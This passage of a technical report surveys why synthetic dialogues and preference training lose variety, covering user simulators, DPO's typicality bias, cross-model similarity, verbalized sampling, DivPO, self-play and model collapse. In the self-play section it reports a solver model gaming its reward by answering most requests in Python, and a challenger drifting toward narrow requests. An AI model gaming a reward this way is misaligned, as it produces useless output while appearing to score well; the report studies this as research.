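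The effect on behaviour is even less predictable. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) measured how well simulated customers covered the range of 483 real customer-service sessions. It tested models with no persona, with personas that the RealUserSim system extracted from real chats, and with the paper's own method, CUE. CUE learns from real sessions to write short instructions about a user's behaviour and style, and adds eight examples from real conversations. Higher scores mean better coverage.

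| Model playing the user | Measure | No persona | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | behaviour | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| | writing style | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | behaviour | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| | writing style | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | behaviour | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| | writing style | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

The RealUserSim personas improved coverage of writing styles with all three models, but they narrowed GPT 5.4 Mini's behaviour. CUE did best throughout, although the comparison isn't quite even because RealUserSim draws on a narrower set of conversations. Instructions about how a user acts, taken from real sessions, can therefore add variety that a biography doesn't.

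Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, blame the lack of variety on the kind of model that plays the user. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned versions predicted their own messages very well and real people's messages much less well. The base models predicted both about equally well, as a good imitator should.

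Base models also drift off topic and away from what the user wanted. Kang and colleagues therefore have a base model write several candidate messages and an instruction-tuned model pick one without changing it. This method gave the best overall accuracy and diversity in their tests. In a constraint pipeline, the instruction-tuned model could pick a candidate that mentions an allergy, but only if the base model writes one.

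### Why preference training narrows a model

Part of the narrowing comes from DPO itself. The formula for its best possible model multiplies each reply's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if one reply's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of 7.4. Small differences in quality, or in the judge's opinion of quality, can therefore make good replies rare.

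The preferences themselves may also favour ordinary text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to psychological findings that people like what is familiar and easy to process. They tested it on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and used a base model's probabilities to measure how typical each reply was. They assumed that the reward has the form

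$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reply's real usefulness, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Putting this reward into the formula for the best possible model gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

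Suppose a base model has three equally good ways to answer Marco and uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With no bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and these shares stay the same. The first answer's share rises to 66% when $\gamma$ is 2 and to 92% when $\gamma$ is 5.

The evidence for the bias is good, but the size of the bias is uncertain. Typical replies may also be clearer or better organized, which would make them more helpful without making them more correct. The estimates of $\alpha$ depend on HelpSteer's rating scale, so they can't be used to predict how much a particular model's outputs will narrow.

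Constraint labels leave less room for a bias towards typical replies than general ratings do, because a reply either meets a constraint, such as giving quantities in metric units, or doesn't. A complete set of mirror pairs can't teach a general preference for typical replies, since every reply is chosen once and rejected once. But GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the dialogues, had already been through preference training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely shifts its preferences as a judge towards predictable writing. The choice of model to write the dialogues therefore probably matters more for variety than the choice of judge.

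### Different models, similar answers

Using several models to write the data may add less variety than their number suggests, because models resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Even with more randomness and a sampling method designed for variety, 61% of answer pairs were above 0.8.

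Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, and many of their other answers were that it is a weaver. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a phrase about phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

The similarity scores are hard to interpret on their own because answers to the same request share a subject. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but a fairer baseline would be many people's answers to the same request. The shared metaphors and phrases are more convincing evidence. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from overlapping data or from one another's output, but the companies' training data is secret.

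Mixing models still helps a little. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned two Llama models on answers from one Llama model, answers from four models of similar size, or answers written by people. They then measured how predictable the new model's answers were to the original Llama, using perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

where $w_t$ is token number $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that every token was completely predictable.

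| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One model of the same size | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models of similar size | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on one model's answers made the output more predictable than before, while training on four models' answers made it less predictable. But going from one model to four closed less than a tenth of the gap to human data. Higher perplexity, meaning less predictable text, isn't always an improvement either, because nonsense is also unpredictable. A second test is more reassuring, since models trained on several sources predicted human-written answers better than those trained on one.

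The single source was always a Llama model, so some of the difference may come from a model learning from its own family. For a constraint pipeline, the result supports using several models to write the conversation histories. However, mixing models in the preference pairs can teach the target model to recognize a style instead of a constraint.

### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a remedy that needs no training. The developer asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. The most likely set of five contains different jokes, whereas the most likely single joke is always the same. The paper reports embedding spread as a percentage, averaged over several models.

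| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The probabilities seem optional, since asking for a plain list accounts for most of the improvement, 59% on stories and 89% on jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise reports that asking for probabilities does about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once.

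An experiment with synthetic maths questions shows that variety can affect the trained model too. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 questions with each method, and Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on each set and averaged their scores on three maths tests.

| Method of writing the questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.2 | 40.7 |
| One question per request | 26.1 | 34.5 |
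| List of five | 30.5 | 42.1 |
| Five with probabilities | 32.7 | 45.5 |

Training on questions written one at a time left both models below the baseline, while training on the same number of questions written in batches improved them. This is a large effect for a one-sentence change to a prompt, although the batched questions may also have differed in difficulty, and results from maths problems may not apply to dialogues.

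A developer could have a model expand five user profiles at a time and ask it to make them different. Asking for several outputs at once also works within a conversation. In a simulation of people being asked to donate to charity, models proposed several next messages and the software picked one at random, in one version using the probabilities the model had given. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the resulting donations were closer to those of real people, and that the simulated donors resisted and changed their minds more. Their language was still more complicated than real people's.

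### Choosing the rare good reply

Lanchantin and colleagues change which replies go into the preference pairs. Their method, diverse preference optimization (DivPO), works as follows:

1. Sample several replies to a prompt and score each with a reward model.
2. Set a threshold $\rho$, a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%, replies scoring at least 7 form the good pool and those scoring at most 3 form the poor pool.
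3. Take the rarest reply in the good pool as the chosen one.
4. Take the most common reply in the poor pool as the rejected one.
5. Train on the pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

When $\rho$ is zero, the method is the same as the usual practice of pairing the best reply with the worst. A reply can count as rare because the model gives it a low probability, because it uses uncommon words, or because another model judges it rare. The method was tested on Llama 3.1 8B, first with a request for a random first name, city and occupation in a fixed format. Every correctly formatted answer counted as equally good. The table shows the version that measures rarity by word frequency.

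| Training | Different names, cities and occupations, as a share of valid answers | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DPO, new pairs during training | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DivPO, new pairs during training | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The model learned the format when trained with DPO, but its answers became more repetitive. With DivPO, it learned the format nearly as well, and its answers were about twice as varied as the original model's.

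On a less artificial task, listing five words for a story with a given title, DivPO produced 74.6% more variety than DPO, with a 6.4% loss in quality. The advantage shrank when the original Llama turned those words into full paragraphs. Sixteen stories with the same title contained 814 different words with DivPO, 15% more than the 708 with DPO.

To adapt DivPO to constraints, a developer would put the replies that meet every constraint in the good pool and those that break some in the poor pool. DivPO chooses the rarest reply in the good pool, which may be one that the judge wrongly passed, so the chosen replies would need a second check. Longer replies also have a lower total probability, so a developer who measures rarity by probability should average it per token, or the model will learn to write needlessly long replies. DivPO's pairs would also lack the balance of mirror pairs, so the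 method makes more sense for ordinary DPO pairs.

### Repeated rounds on the model's own output

The two DPO rows in the table show that a model can lose more variety when it trains on new replies sampled from itself as it changes. Variety fell from 24.1% to 20.4% with fixed pairs and to 8.5% with new pairs, because a model that writes narrower replies also gets narrower training data. Despite this risk, the *Apertus 1.5* results suggest that sampling fresh replies can make a model better at following instructions.

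Repetition also makes reinforcement learning less effective. *PRISM* (2026) describes how improvement stalls once the sampled replies are all variants of the same solution. In GRPO, for instance, nearly identical replies usually get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, go further and let the model write the requests as well. This is self-play in the competitive sense. One copy of Llama 3.2 3B acts as a challenger that writes requests, and the same model acts as a solver that answers them. For each request $q_i$, the solver writes $G$ answers, a reward model scores them, and the average is

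$$V(q_i) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(q_i, a_i^j)$$

The solver learns to write answers that score above this average. The challenger's reward is $-V(q_i)$, so it learns to write requests that the solver answers badly.

The method worked about as well as reinforcement learning on an existing set of requests. The self-play model beat the original model in 40.6% of comparisons, and the model trained on existing requests beat it in 40.9%. A model compared with itself would win a third of the time and tie a third. Applying self-play after training on the existing requests raised the win rate to 43.1%.

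However, the game sometimes degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whatever the question. The researchers fixed this by giving both players a second reward based on a seven-point checklist for clear requests and helpful answers. Without this second reward, self-play after conventional training lowered the win rate to 40.0%.

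Even with the checklist, the model got worse on Koala, a set of requests typical of chatbot users. Kuba and colleagues think this was because the challenger's requests had drifted towards a structured style. One request after 500 rounds was about Montessori classrooms, and one after 1,000 was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank. The rewards favoured difficulty and clarity but not variety. A simulated user trained to break an assistant's rules could similarly drift towards a few tricks that always work.

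A simple model shows why variety shrinks over many rounds even without a bad reward. Suppose an assistant can open its replies in many ways, and each new version copies the frequencies found in $n$ training examples. Let $D_t$ be the chance that two random replies open differently after $t$ rounds. If each example has a probability $f$ of coming from people and otherwise comes from the previous version, then on average

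$$D_{t+1} = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\Big[(1-f)^2 D_t + \big(1-(1-f)^2\big) D_0\Big]$$

With no human data and 100 examples per round, variety falls to 90% of its original level after ten rounds and 37% after a hundred. Some openings drop out of the sample by chance, and once an opening is gone, no later version can learn it. If 10% of the examples come from people, variety levels off at 95%, because those examples reintroduce lost openings.

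Real models show the same pattern, known as model collapse. Schaffelder and Gatt cite a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues in which models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lost the ability to model human text. They also cite evidence that vocabulary and sentence structure narrow more than meaning does. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models got steadily worse when each round's synthetic data replaced all earlier data, but not when it was added to the original data.

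Huang and colleagues generate their dialogues only once, so they have little reason to worry about collapse. A developer who repeats the process should add each round's dialogues to the earlier ones and start each round from real material, such as descriptions of actual chatbots, users' opening messages and constraints that people have typed. Measuring distinct-2 on the same prompts after each round would show whether the replies are getting more repetitive while the developer can still go back to an earlier version.
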